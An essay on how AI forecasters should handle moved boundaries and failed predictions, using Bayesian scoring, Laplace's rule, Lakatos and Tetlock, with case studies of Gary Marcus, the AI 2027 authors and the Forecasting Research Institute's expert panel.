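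Moving the boundary also worsens the forecast's Brier score, where lower is better. A sceptic who stays 80% confident of a stall gives each new capability a 22% chance of arriving (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%), and averages 0.61 if three arrive. A sceptic who updates after each arrival gives 22%, then 48%, then 65%, and averages 0.33. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than even the second sceptic, who started out too confident of a stall.

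A year in which the capability doesn't arrive is also evidence. It favours a stall by 3 to 1, because the chance of such a year is 90% in a stall and 30% if the trend holds. Over ten years in which the trend holds, we would expect about seven arrivals and three failures to arrive, which together favour the trend by about 30,000 to 1. A sceptic who treats each arrival as irrelevant but counts the three failures will conclude that the evidence favours a stall by 27 to 1. An optimist can make the same mistake if progress has stalled. Ten years might then bring one arrival and nine failures, which together favour a stall by about 2,800 to 1. If the optimist dismisses each failure as a short delay, only the arrival counts, and it favours the trend by 7 to 1.

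The result depends on the probabilities the sceptic assigned at the start. If the sceptic had given each arrival a 40% chance under a stall, the three arrivals would favour the trend by only 5.4 to 1, and belief in a stall would fall to 43%. This version of the stall forecast loses less credibility because it ruled out less. The calculation also assumes that the three arrivals are separate pieces of evidence. If a single breakthrough led to all three, together they provide little more evidence than one arrival would.

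### A stall as a yearly risk

A sceptic has a good defence against this calculation. Someone who buys flood insurance every year isn't wrong each time the house stays dry, and a stall is a similar risk, because researchers could run out of ideas, or investors out of patience, in any year. If the risk is 10% a year, there is a 59% chance of five years without a stall, and the risk in the sixth year is still 10%.

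Nobody knows what the yearly risk is, though, so each year without a stall is evidence that it is low. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to take this into account. Call the yearly risk *h* and start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of *n* years without a stall is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. After *n* such years, the probability density of *h* is therefore (*n* + 1)(1 − *h*)ⁿ, and the chance of a stall in the next year is the average of *h*:

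∫ *h* (*n* + 1)(1 − *h*)ⁿ d*h* = 1 / (*n* + 2), for *h* from 0 to 1

The chance of a stall is a half before any evidence, a fifth after three years of progress and a tenth after eight. It never reaches zero, so a sceptic can still treat a stall as possible however long AI keeps improving, but has to consider it less likely each year.

After *n* years without a stall, the same reasoning gives a chance of *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) that one begins in the next *k* years. With no evidence, the chance for the first four years is 4/5, or 80%. After three years without a stall, the chance for the following four years is 4/8, or 50%.

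Two sceptics can both start out 80% confident that AI progress will stall, watch the same three years of progress, and end up at about 1% and 50%. The first claimed that AI was already at its limits, so the next capability probably wouldn't arrive. The second claimed that a stall could start in any year, possibly after several years of progress. Both claims are reasonable, but a sceptic who makes the first, is wrong three times, and then says they always meant the second has changed the forecast.

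A uniform prior is a strange place to start, because it implies a 50% chance of a stall in the first year, and few people believe that. If a forecaster started at 10%, as if they had already seen eight years without a stall, their estimate would still fall, but more slowly, to 7.7% after three more such years.

A yearly risk also has to be a number that somebody can score. After five years without a stall, a forecaster who said 5% each year will have given that outcome only 2.4 times the probability that one who said 20% did, but 25 times the probability that one who said 50% did. Someone who said that AI "could stall at any time" made no prediction that those five years could count against.

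### Honest revisions and excuses

Scientists rarely abandon a theory the first time it fails, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought they were often right not to. He described a research programme as a core of ideas surrounded by supporting assumptions, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain the failure away.

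The essay *Summits and Goalposts* applies this distinction to AI. Its example of a degenerating programme is Ptolemaic astronomy, which added circles to the planets' orbits to fit what astronomers had already seen. (Historians doubt that astronomers added as many circles as is usually claimed.) Its example of a progressive one is the discovery of Neptune. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be, and Johann Galle found it there.

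Progressive adjustments can still be wrong. Lakatos's test is a way to identify who took a risk, but their predictions still have to be checked by observation. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculation Galle had used, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it, because the fault was in Newton's theory.

When AI crosses a sceptic's boundary, the sceptic might say that the system only memorised the answers. That reply is an excuse on its own, but it becomes a progressive adjustment if the sceptic also predicts that the same system will score below 30% on problems of the same kind written after its training ended.

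*Summits and Goalposts* considers the ARC-AGI puzzles a progressive series. François Chollet based the first version on a theory of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. After OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on it in late 2024, a second version followed to test skills such as combining several rules, and then a third to test exploring and planning. Each version specifies in advance what the next step would look like.

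That is a good defence of the designers, but not of a forecaster who cites each new version as evidence of a stall. The designers look for puzzles that current models fail, so a low score at release is nearly certain whether or not AI is improving. How quickly scores then rise is better evidence. Models took about a year to approach human level on the second version. On the third, GPT-6 Astra was well past halfway after about six months, even under the standard harness.

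Tetlock studied how experts explain their failed predictions. He called these explanations belief-system defences, and they work equally well for both sides of the argument about AI. The examples in this table are invented.

| Defence | From someone who expected a stall | From someone who expected rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conditions didn't hold | "I meant scaling alone, and developers found a new technique" | "I meant progress without government interference" |
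| Something unforeseeable happened | "Nobody could have predicted that much investment" | "A war cut off the supply of chips" |
| It almost happened | "Without one lucky breakthrough, AI would have stalled" | "The model existed, but the company cancelled it" |
| Only the timing was wrong | "The wall is a little further away" | "AGI has slipped by two years" |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn investors too early" | "Better to prepare for AGI too early" |

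Any of these explanations for a failed forecast can be true. A war could cut off the supply of chips, for example. But people use them selectively, a habit Tetlock summed up in the subtitle of a 1998 paper, "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". An optimist whose forecast came true because of one lucky breakthrough should say so as readily as a sceptic whose forecast failed because of one.

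Tetlock also measured how much the experts changed their minds. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was. He used the resulting likelihood ratio to calculate how much each expert should have changed their mind. Experts who turned out to be wrong changed their minds much less than their own estimates implied they should.

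### When the test really was poor

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Moving the boundary this way is sometimes justified. Chess, for example, turned out to be a bad sign of intelligence, and people could only find that out by building a machine that played it.

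*The AI Progress Paradox* makes this argument with the AP Biology exam, which American students take for college credit. The essay says that a few years before GPT-4 did well on the exam, almost anyone would have expected that to require substantial reasoning. Shallow reasoning plus an enormous store of knowledge turned out to be enough. Driverless cars show how parts of a problem can stay hidden until others are solved. Engineers couldn't find out how the cars would handle a fire scene until the cars could drive well enough to encounter one. Few people, if any, predicted that protesters would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, or that one would drive into wet concrete.

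It is fair to give a passed test less weight if the test turns out to have been poor, but if that excuses every pass, no test can ever count. If three of a sceptic's tests in a row have turned out to be poor, the sceptic is probably bad at choosing tests. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the fourth is also poor is 4/5. If AI has a 70% chance of passing a poor test within a year, it has at least a 56% chance of passing the fourth test in that time. A sceptic who blames the last three tests therefore can't also be 90% sure that AI will fail the next one.

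Definitions can also become weaker. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, and that some people have since weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do much economically useful work. They are right that a forecaster who predicted AGI in the original sense and now celebrates it in a weaker sense has moved the boundary. But "robust and flexible" competence is hard to score, and someone who stated an economic definition before making the forecast hasn't moved the boundary.

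The argument became more pressing in September 2026. Three days after OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither a definition nor enough evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that AGI had arrived but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI if users decide for themselves whether a system meets the definition.

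### Three conditions for moving a boundary

A forecaster who wants to replace a boundary without losing the evidence can do so under three conditions:

1. **Record the miss.** The forecaster publishes the old boundary in its original wording, with its date and confidence, and says that AI crossed it.
2. **Draw the new line before the next result.** Otherwise the forecaster can put it just beyond whatever AI has done.
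3. **Change the confidence.** The amount should follow from how unlikely the forecaster had said the result was. A forecaster who thinks the result deserves no weight should explain why, and apply the same reason to the next test.

The same conditions apply to an optimist whose predicted date has passed. The forecaster records the old date, gives a new one along with a prediction that can be checked before then, and becomes less confident in the method that produced the old date.

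How much a failed forecast should count against the forecaster depends on how confident it was. *2025 in AI predictions* grades many forecasts, including one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. (These are famous unsolved math problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) No model did. Someone who gave it a 1% chance had put about 2.5 times as much probability on that outcome, so the miss calls for some humility but not a new worldview. Victor Taelin's miss counts for more, because he was confident enough to offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

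Some forecasters already write down the second condition. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for the 2024 essay of the same name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers who disagree with a grade can at least see what would settle the matter.

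Intermediate predictions help too, because a forecast with only a final date gives people no reason to update until it is too late. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a forecast but says that predictions for the years in between would have helped. It restates the forecast so that it can be proven wrong, and estimates that this version has about a 6% chance of coming true.

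### Gary Marcus, 2022 to 2026

Marcus has long predicted trouble for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In his 2018 paper *Deep Learning*, he wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. In March 2022, he wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that "we may already be running into scaling limits". He cited research in which larger models did little better on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols, the explicit rules and codes of traditional software.

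GPT-4, which Marcus counts as a huge advance, came out a year later. It didn't contradict the essay, which gave no date and no level of capability that AI would fail to reach. About three years after the essay, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he wrote that he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. He conceded that the essay "didn't specifically say" there would be one more and then none, but called that outcome broadly consistent with his warnings. Two more leaps, or none, would also have been consistent with them.

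The essay does make a narrower claim, that adding data and computing power to existing designs would not lead to AGI and that developers would need new techniques. Marcus says in an interview in Communications of the ACM that this is what the essay was about, and he repeated the point in May 2026 in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. That describes the argument fairly, though the title is broader. The claim also has some support, because models without reasoning training have improved less than half as fast as the frontier on Epoch AI's index. But a forecaster who expected new techniques to keep the trend going would have predicted the same result, so it does little to show which forecast was better.

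Marcus's later predictions are much easier to check. In *Review of past predictions*, he graded his earlier ones and sorted 25 new ones for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, which is about as accurate as high-confidence predictions should be. Several had little content, such as the predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would keep rising, and most optimists would have agreed with them. Others were riskier, including the prediction that there would be no AGI in 2025, which contradicted Elon Musk.

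Marcus's record on investors is less clear-cut. He admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round, let alone one at a valuation of over $150 billion. That meets the first condition. He then predicted, with medium confidence, that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that 2025 *will* be known as the year of the peak bubble, but that valuations may go up before they fall. His wording became more confident after a miss, and the added qualification means that a rise no longer counts against him. OpenAI is now seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To make the new prediction testable, Marcus would have to give a date by which valuations will fall and a level they will fall below.

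In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus thought it unlikely that reliable agents would be truly advancing AI research by the end of 2025, and he was probably right. He also thought that agents like those in *AI 2027* would most likely remain in a demonstration phase "for years". For programming, that was wrong within a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026. Marcus's summary of 2025 is that agents didn't prove reliable. Both can be true, since people pay for plenty of unreliable tools, but "not reliable" is a different boundary from "still a demo", which AI has already crossed.

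In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the puzzles it solves. This may vindicate him, but it could equally support the rival view that a large enough neural network learns to handle symbols without anyone building them in. Marcus notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works, so both sides have reason to wait. Before claiming the result, each side would need to have described the internal workings of the kind of neural network it expected to fail or succeed.

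On AGI, Marcus has kept to a boundary he set long before the result. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had agreed with Brundage in December 2024. That list fully satisfies the second condition, but it provides little evidence about the third because the odds in their bet favour Marcus so heavily. He also expects his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than those for 2025, because research has become more varied and open-minded. This is a real change in confidence, although he did not quantify it.

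### A forecast of no AGI by 2030

In April 2025, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would still not be imminent. Most people could probably agree on whether the first part came true if AI is still far from any definition of AGI by then. The second part is harder to judge, because even a clairvoyant who could see the world on that day would have to ask how many years away counts as imminent, and who has to see it that way.

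One of the author's reasons was ARC-AGI-2, then a few weeks old. They listed seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, that had all scored 0.0%, and wrote that a chart of the results would mostly be a flat line. Others on the forum objected. One noted that two of the models now scored slightly above zero on the leaderboard, and suggested that scores might jump within one or two model generations. Another made the point that new benchmarks are built from tasks current models fail.

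The author replied that a high score would show incremental progress toward AGI and several years without one would show slow progress, but even a score of 100% would not prove that a system was AGI. The author hoped that models would solve the test within the next few years, and they approached human level in about a year.

By the author's own standard, that is evidence of progress, and the flat line no longer supports the forecast. The result should lower the author's confidence somewhat, though it doesn't refute the forecast, since the author had said beforehand that even a perfect score wouldn't. The author gave no probabilities, but suppose, for illustration, that they were 95% sure there would be no AGI by 2030, and thought a result this early had a 30% chance if AGI was far off and a 60% chance if it was near. The result would then lower their confidence to about 90%. Someone who ignores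 it and moves on to ARC-AGI-3 stays about five points too confident, and that error will grow after Astra's scores on that test.

The author also proposed AI replacing human workers as a better sign of progress than puzzles, provided it happens in several kinds of job that can't be reduced to written step-by-step instructions. With a specific number of jobs and a date, that would make a good boundary for the years before 2030.

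The same author also criticized the other side, arguing that the theory of a sudden AI leap past human ability fits almost any level of performance today, and that people made the same argument before ChatGPT and before AlphaGo. This is Popper's objection, and a good one. Forecasters who expect a leap can answer it only by predicting what will happen before the leap.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

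*AI 2027* describes a succession of increasingly capable systems, with numbers attached to many of the steps. Marcus objected that the story depended on a string of unlikely events. He gave eight of them a 5% chance each, treated them as independent, and calculated a probability of about 4 in 100 billion that all eight would happen. Their independence is doubtful, because a company that succeeds at one step is better placed for the next. Even so, any story this detailed is improbable as a whole, so readers should grade its parts separately.

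In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70–90%. They also recorded misses. The scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened. A survey also showed no rise in how prominent AI was in people's minds, and they called this their biggest error.

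The August grade excludes older predictions, about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, that the earlier one included, so the rise from 65% may partly reflect the change of sample. The AI Futures Project (2026), the organisation behind the scenario, explained that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, which made later progress look smaller than it was and the grades look too low.

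Forecast dates for AGI have moved both earlier and later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates, with the reasons its authors remember for changing them. Each date is a median, meaning the forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
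| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that the AI 2027 authors had pushed back their date for the apocalypse. The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027. They had considered it the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. Comparing the old most likely year with a new median exaggerates the change.

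Lifland openly lists bad reasons for his revisions as well as good ones. He writes that he forgets why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but thinks it was partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines. His median also moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If forecasters can predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now, so a long run in one direction suggests that he was updating too slowly. It isn't proof, because five revisions are few and surprises about AI may more often point in one direction. He has since moved his median later twice and then earlier again.

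The hardest case is a change Kokotajlo made in April 2026. He, Lifland and Halstead forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this would happen. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

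This made his milestone easier to reach, which is what an optimist with a moved boundary would do. Tripling a horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of one doubling every four months, the cut brings the date forward by about six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so the cut could account for roughly a third of the change. (The share would be smaller if growth speeds up, as his model allows.)

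Kokotajlo's change only partly counts as moving the boundary. AI hadn't crossed the three-year line, and the event that settles the forecast, a company preferring to lose its engineers, stayed the same. He also published the change before the next result, along with his reason and its effect on his confidence. The weak part is his reason, that Opus 4.6 was impressive. Its measured time horizon was already in the forecasting model and had helped convince him that the trend was faster. If its impressiveness mostly reflects that time horizon, he counted the same evidence twice.

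An earlier change has received less attention. *AI 2027* forecast a "superhuman coder", which Lifland describes as somewhat stronger than the automated coder that its authors now forecast. A reader who compares dates from before and after the switch will think the forecast was slightly more accurate than it really was.

By August the authors doubted that any finite time horizon would mark the arrival of an automated coder, and they added two ways of estimating the date. The one they trust most uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

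The answer depends heavily on the first number. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and that would delay the automated coder to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that all three of his methods gave basically the same date. But the methods share an author, and the update says its authors could have chosen their estimates with an answer in mind, despite trying not to.

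The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters admit that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had been assuming it all along. Because they announced the condition before the results came in, it isn't an excuse of the kind Tetlock described, but it does reduce the forecasts' predictive content. If a government restricts training in 2027 and there is no automated coder by 2030, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

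A forecast that assumes nobody intervenes to slow AI progress can be made unconditional by adding the probability of an intervention and a forecast for that case. Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes and a 10% chance if somebody does, and puts the chance of an intervention at 30%. The overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, and it can be scored whether or not anyone intervenes.

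## Whether any boundary for a stall is meaningful

A forecaster can keep a boundary fixed for years, record every miss honestly, and still have drawn it somewhere meaningless. One argument concludes that this is true of every boundary for a stall:

1. AI is much better at some things than at others, so there is no single level of ability at which it could stop.
2. Informed people who read the same description of a level disagree about whether AI has already reached it.
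3. Any line sharp enough to settle a forecast is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, finding out which side of the line the world ended up on tells us nothing about the future.

The first three statements are largely true, but they support a weaker conclusion than the fourth.

### Uneven abilities

AI is uneven even within one company, as the very different success rates of OpenAI's agents on different kinds of work show.

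Progress can still stop even if AI has no single level of ability. AI has stalled if new systems are no better than old ones at anything, and it hasn't if they are better at everything. The difficult cases are those where AI improves at some things and not others.

Suppose that over two years the time horizon for software doubles three times and the one for household robots doesn't change. An index that gives software 80% of the weight rises by 2.4 doublings, and one that gives it 20% rises by 0.6. Under the test suggested earlier, fewer than 1.7 doublings in two years is a slowdown, so AI has slowed down according to the second index but not the first.

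Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because rents can rise while petrol gets cheaper. They publish the weights in their price indices, and few people conclude that inflation is meaningless. A forecaster can likewise publish in advance how much weight each kind of AI progress gets, or forecast software and robots separately.

### One description, three readings

The best evidence that informed people interpret the same level differently comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results from the institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel answers monthly surveys about AI, as do groups of superforecasters and members of the public.

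One survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used and summarised the same scenarios.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | AI reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI does years of research in months or even days |
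| Software | AI handles about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Robots | They load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than most people | They do the dishes as quickly as people | They can help in any home or factory |

In the slow scenario, AI can also resolve most customer complaints and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it is about as reliable as a human professional in 2025 and costs no more than that person's salary.

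Experts in the survey predicted what share of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030. On average, they expected 28% to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

People understood the slow scenario in at least three ways. Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is almost a stall. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it described "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and put the chance of AI reaching that level by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

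The critic pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. Calling this much progress "slow", and offering no slower option, might also raise panellists' expectations of AI.

The author, who was not speaking officially for the institute, answered that panellists only had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The institute had tried versions that described current AI, but these also lengthened the survey. Other questions allowed for much less progress.

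The reply is right about how the categories work, but it also means nobody can interpret the 28% as a forecast of a stall. A panellist who expected AI to stop improving the next day would have chosen "slow", and so would one who expected it to do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs.

The critic suggested several reasons why people read such descriptions so differently. Some readers treat the listed abilities as everything AI can do, while others treat them as a few examples out of thousands. Readers also disagree about whether a novel has to be good to show that a system can write one, and whether succeeding 80% of the time is enough.

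A forecaster can reduce these disagreements by testing each ability separately. Doing half of all eight-hour software jobs is close to having a 50% time horizon of eight hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded on METR's tasks in February 2026. Someone could still object that METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance jobs, but that dispute is much narrower than whether AI is near AGI. A researcher could investigate it by giving an AI system 100 freelance jobs and asking the clients which results they would pay for.

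### Vote shares and probabilities

The panel's report originally presented the two averages as probabilities, a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question was about shares of a future vote, which can be very different from probabilities. The blog post *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) gives the example of a candidate whose forecast vote share is 52%, with a standard error of 2 points. The candidate has an 84% chance of winning, because losing would require a result more than one standard error below the forecast.

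With the panel, the same answer can come from people with very different beliefs. Take two panellists, Ana and Ben (their numbers are invented).

| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 25% |
| Share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 80% |
| Share that will choose "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 4% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

Ana's expected share is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%, and Ben's is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, also 23%. Ben thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as Ana does, but she expects more of the panel to say it has happened when it hasn't. A panellist's expected share is certain to equal the chance they give rapid progress only if they trust the whole panel to judge correctly.

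The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. Under absolute error, it would be the median, which is 15% for Ana and 4% for Ben. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

The forum critic noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal raised it with the institute, which corrected the wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the report a few weeks later, quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how people understood the question when they answered. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute objected that the error didn't greatly affect its results, which is fair, since it concerned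 one question out of 18.

The institute had good reason to ask about votes, since it can count them and score the forecasts even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal suggested asking each panellist both for their own probability and for how the panel would vote if that panellist turned out to be right. Ana and Ben would then have given different answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a question that avoids the problem: how likely is it that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists? In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 80%. This is a real probability, and the institute can score it by counting votes. But the post defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a footnote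 refers to top human performance.

Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities directly. The average economist in their survey gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. That is well above the panel's 28%, but the two surveys had different respondents, so the wording may not explain the gap.

The panel took a shortened version of the economists' survey in February 2026, and its median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance. The median expert had also said 20% in 2025, when the question was about votes. The match could mean that many panellists had treated the earlier question as one about probability. It could also be a coincidence, since AI had changed a good deal in between.

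### Heaps and recessions

The claim that any sharp line is arbitrary is a version of the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repeating this step we reach the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The same argument applies to time horizons. If an AI system with a horizon of 167 hours can complete month-long projects, surely one with a horizon a minute shorter can too. After 10,020 such steps, the argument implies that a system with a horizon of zero can complete them.

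Philosophers disagree about which step goes wrong. One response, supervaluationism, is especially useful to forecasters. It holds that a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and neither true nor false otherwise. For example, the OECD's stall line for software had two reasonable versions. Claude Opus 4.5 was between them, so it was a borderline case. Claude Opus 4.6 was above both, so the OECD's plateau had clearly failed even though the exact line was arbitrary.

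Economists have long drawn such lines for recessions. One popular rule defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. Anyone can apply it as soon as the figures come out, but it is crude. Initial figures showed American output falling in the first two quarters of 2022, but employers kept hiring, and few economists now call that a recession. More than two years later, revisions turned the second fall into a small rise, so the period no longer met the rule. The rule also excludes the 2001 recession, because on current figures output never fell for two quarters in a row.

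In the United States, the accepted judgment of whether and when a recession occurred comes from a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research. It considers how deep, widespread and long a decline was, using data on employment, incomes, spending and production. This process is careful but slow. The committee announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, and it announced the start of the 2001 recession in the month that recession ended.

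A forecaster who expects AI to stall could use both a rule and a committee. A rule such as "the best horizon rises by less than 25% in two years" would give a provisional answer, which the committee could overturn within six months if, for instance, the test had become too easy.

A sharp rule can also have unintended results. For the panel's question about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the institute will have models tested on the original April 2025 version if the problems change. This sensibly protects against the test becoming easier, but Epoch AI has since corrected many of the problems, so following the rule would mean going back to the faulty set.

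### What an arbitrary line can still tell us

A boundary is informative if the world on one side tends to differ from the world on the other in ways people care about. It can be informative even if someone could just as well have drawn it slightly higher or lower.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow by 2030, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 are 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Life satisfaction around the world hardly differs between the scenarios, so the experts think the boundary between slow and rapid progress matters much more for health than for happiness.

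The experts expect very different death rates on either side of the line, which is a reason to think the line is meaningful. These expectations are only beliefs, though, and people who understood "slow" differently were imagining different worlds when they answered.

Disagreement among judges makes their verdict weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose a panel calls progress slow 80% of the time when it really is slow and 20% of the time when it isn't. A verdict of "slow" then has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. The verdict would be uninformative only if the panel were equally likely to say "slow" in either case.

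Forecasters can also learn from a sharp but arbitrary line. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier, by the end of 2030. Fewer than a quarter expected at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the corrected hardest tier, so it would presumably have done at least as well on the easier problems. Although 75% is not a natural boundary, the result shows that most of the panel greatly underestimated progress in mathematics.

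The panel's forecasts of time horizons did better. In April and May 2026, the median expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to between three and four hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasters were right that AI could reach about this level, but it did so more than seven months before the end of the year.

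### Research that speeds itself up

Some boundaries might not be arbitrary. One candidate is the point at which AI research begins to sustain its own acceleration, because better AI speeds up the research that produces even better AI.

The outcome depends on how much each doubling of AI ability speeds up research, and how much more research the next doubling takes. Suppose AI does all the research and works twice as fast each time its ability doubles. But the easiest ideas come first, so each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last.

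Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if *k* is 1.8, and 30% more if *k* is 2.6. The OECD used these same rules for its accelerating and slowing scenarios. The boundary between the two is at *k* = 2, where every doubling takes the same time. It resembles the point at which each person with a disease infects exactly one other, which separates epidemics that grow from those that die out.

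The difference grows over time. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings would take only 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months. Physical limits would end the process first. Karger and colleagues describe economic models by Trammell and Korinek in which AI that automates both production and research creates similar feedback, which could make economic growth accelerate.

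The line becomes less clear when people still do some of the work. Suppose *k* is 1.8 and AI does 90% of the work, measured by time. When AI becomes twice as fast, the total time falls from 1 to 0.45 + 0.10, or 0.55. This makes research 1.82 times as fast, just enough for the next doubling to come sooner. When AI becomes twice as fast again, the total falls to 0.325, and research speeds up by only 1.69 times, which isn't enough. The human part takes as long as before, so its share of the total grows. One of the institute's panellists made a similar point about the economy, that a bottleneck in the Suez Canal would cost far more if global shipping greatly increased. AI research could therefore cross the line and fall back below it, unless AI also takes over the remaining 10%.

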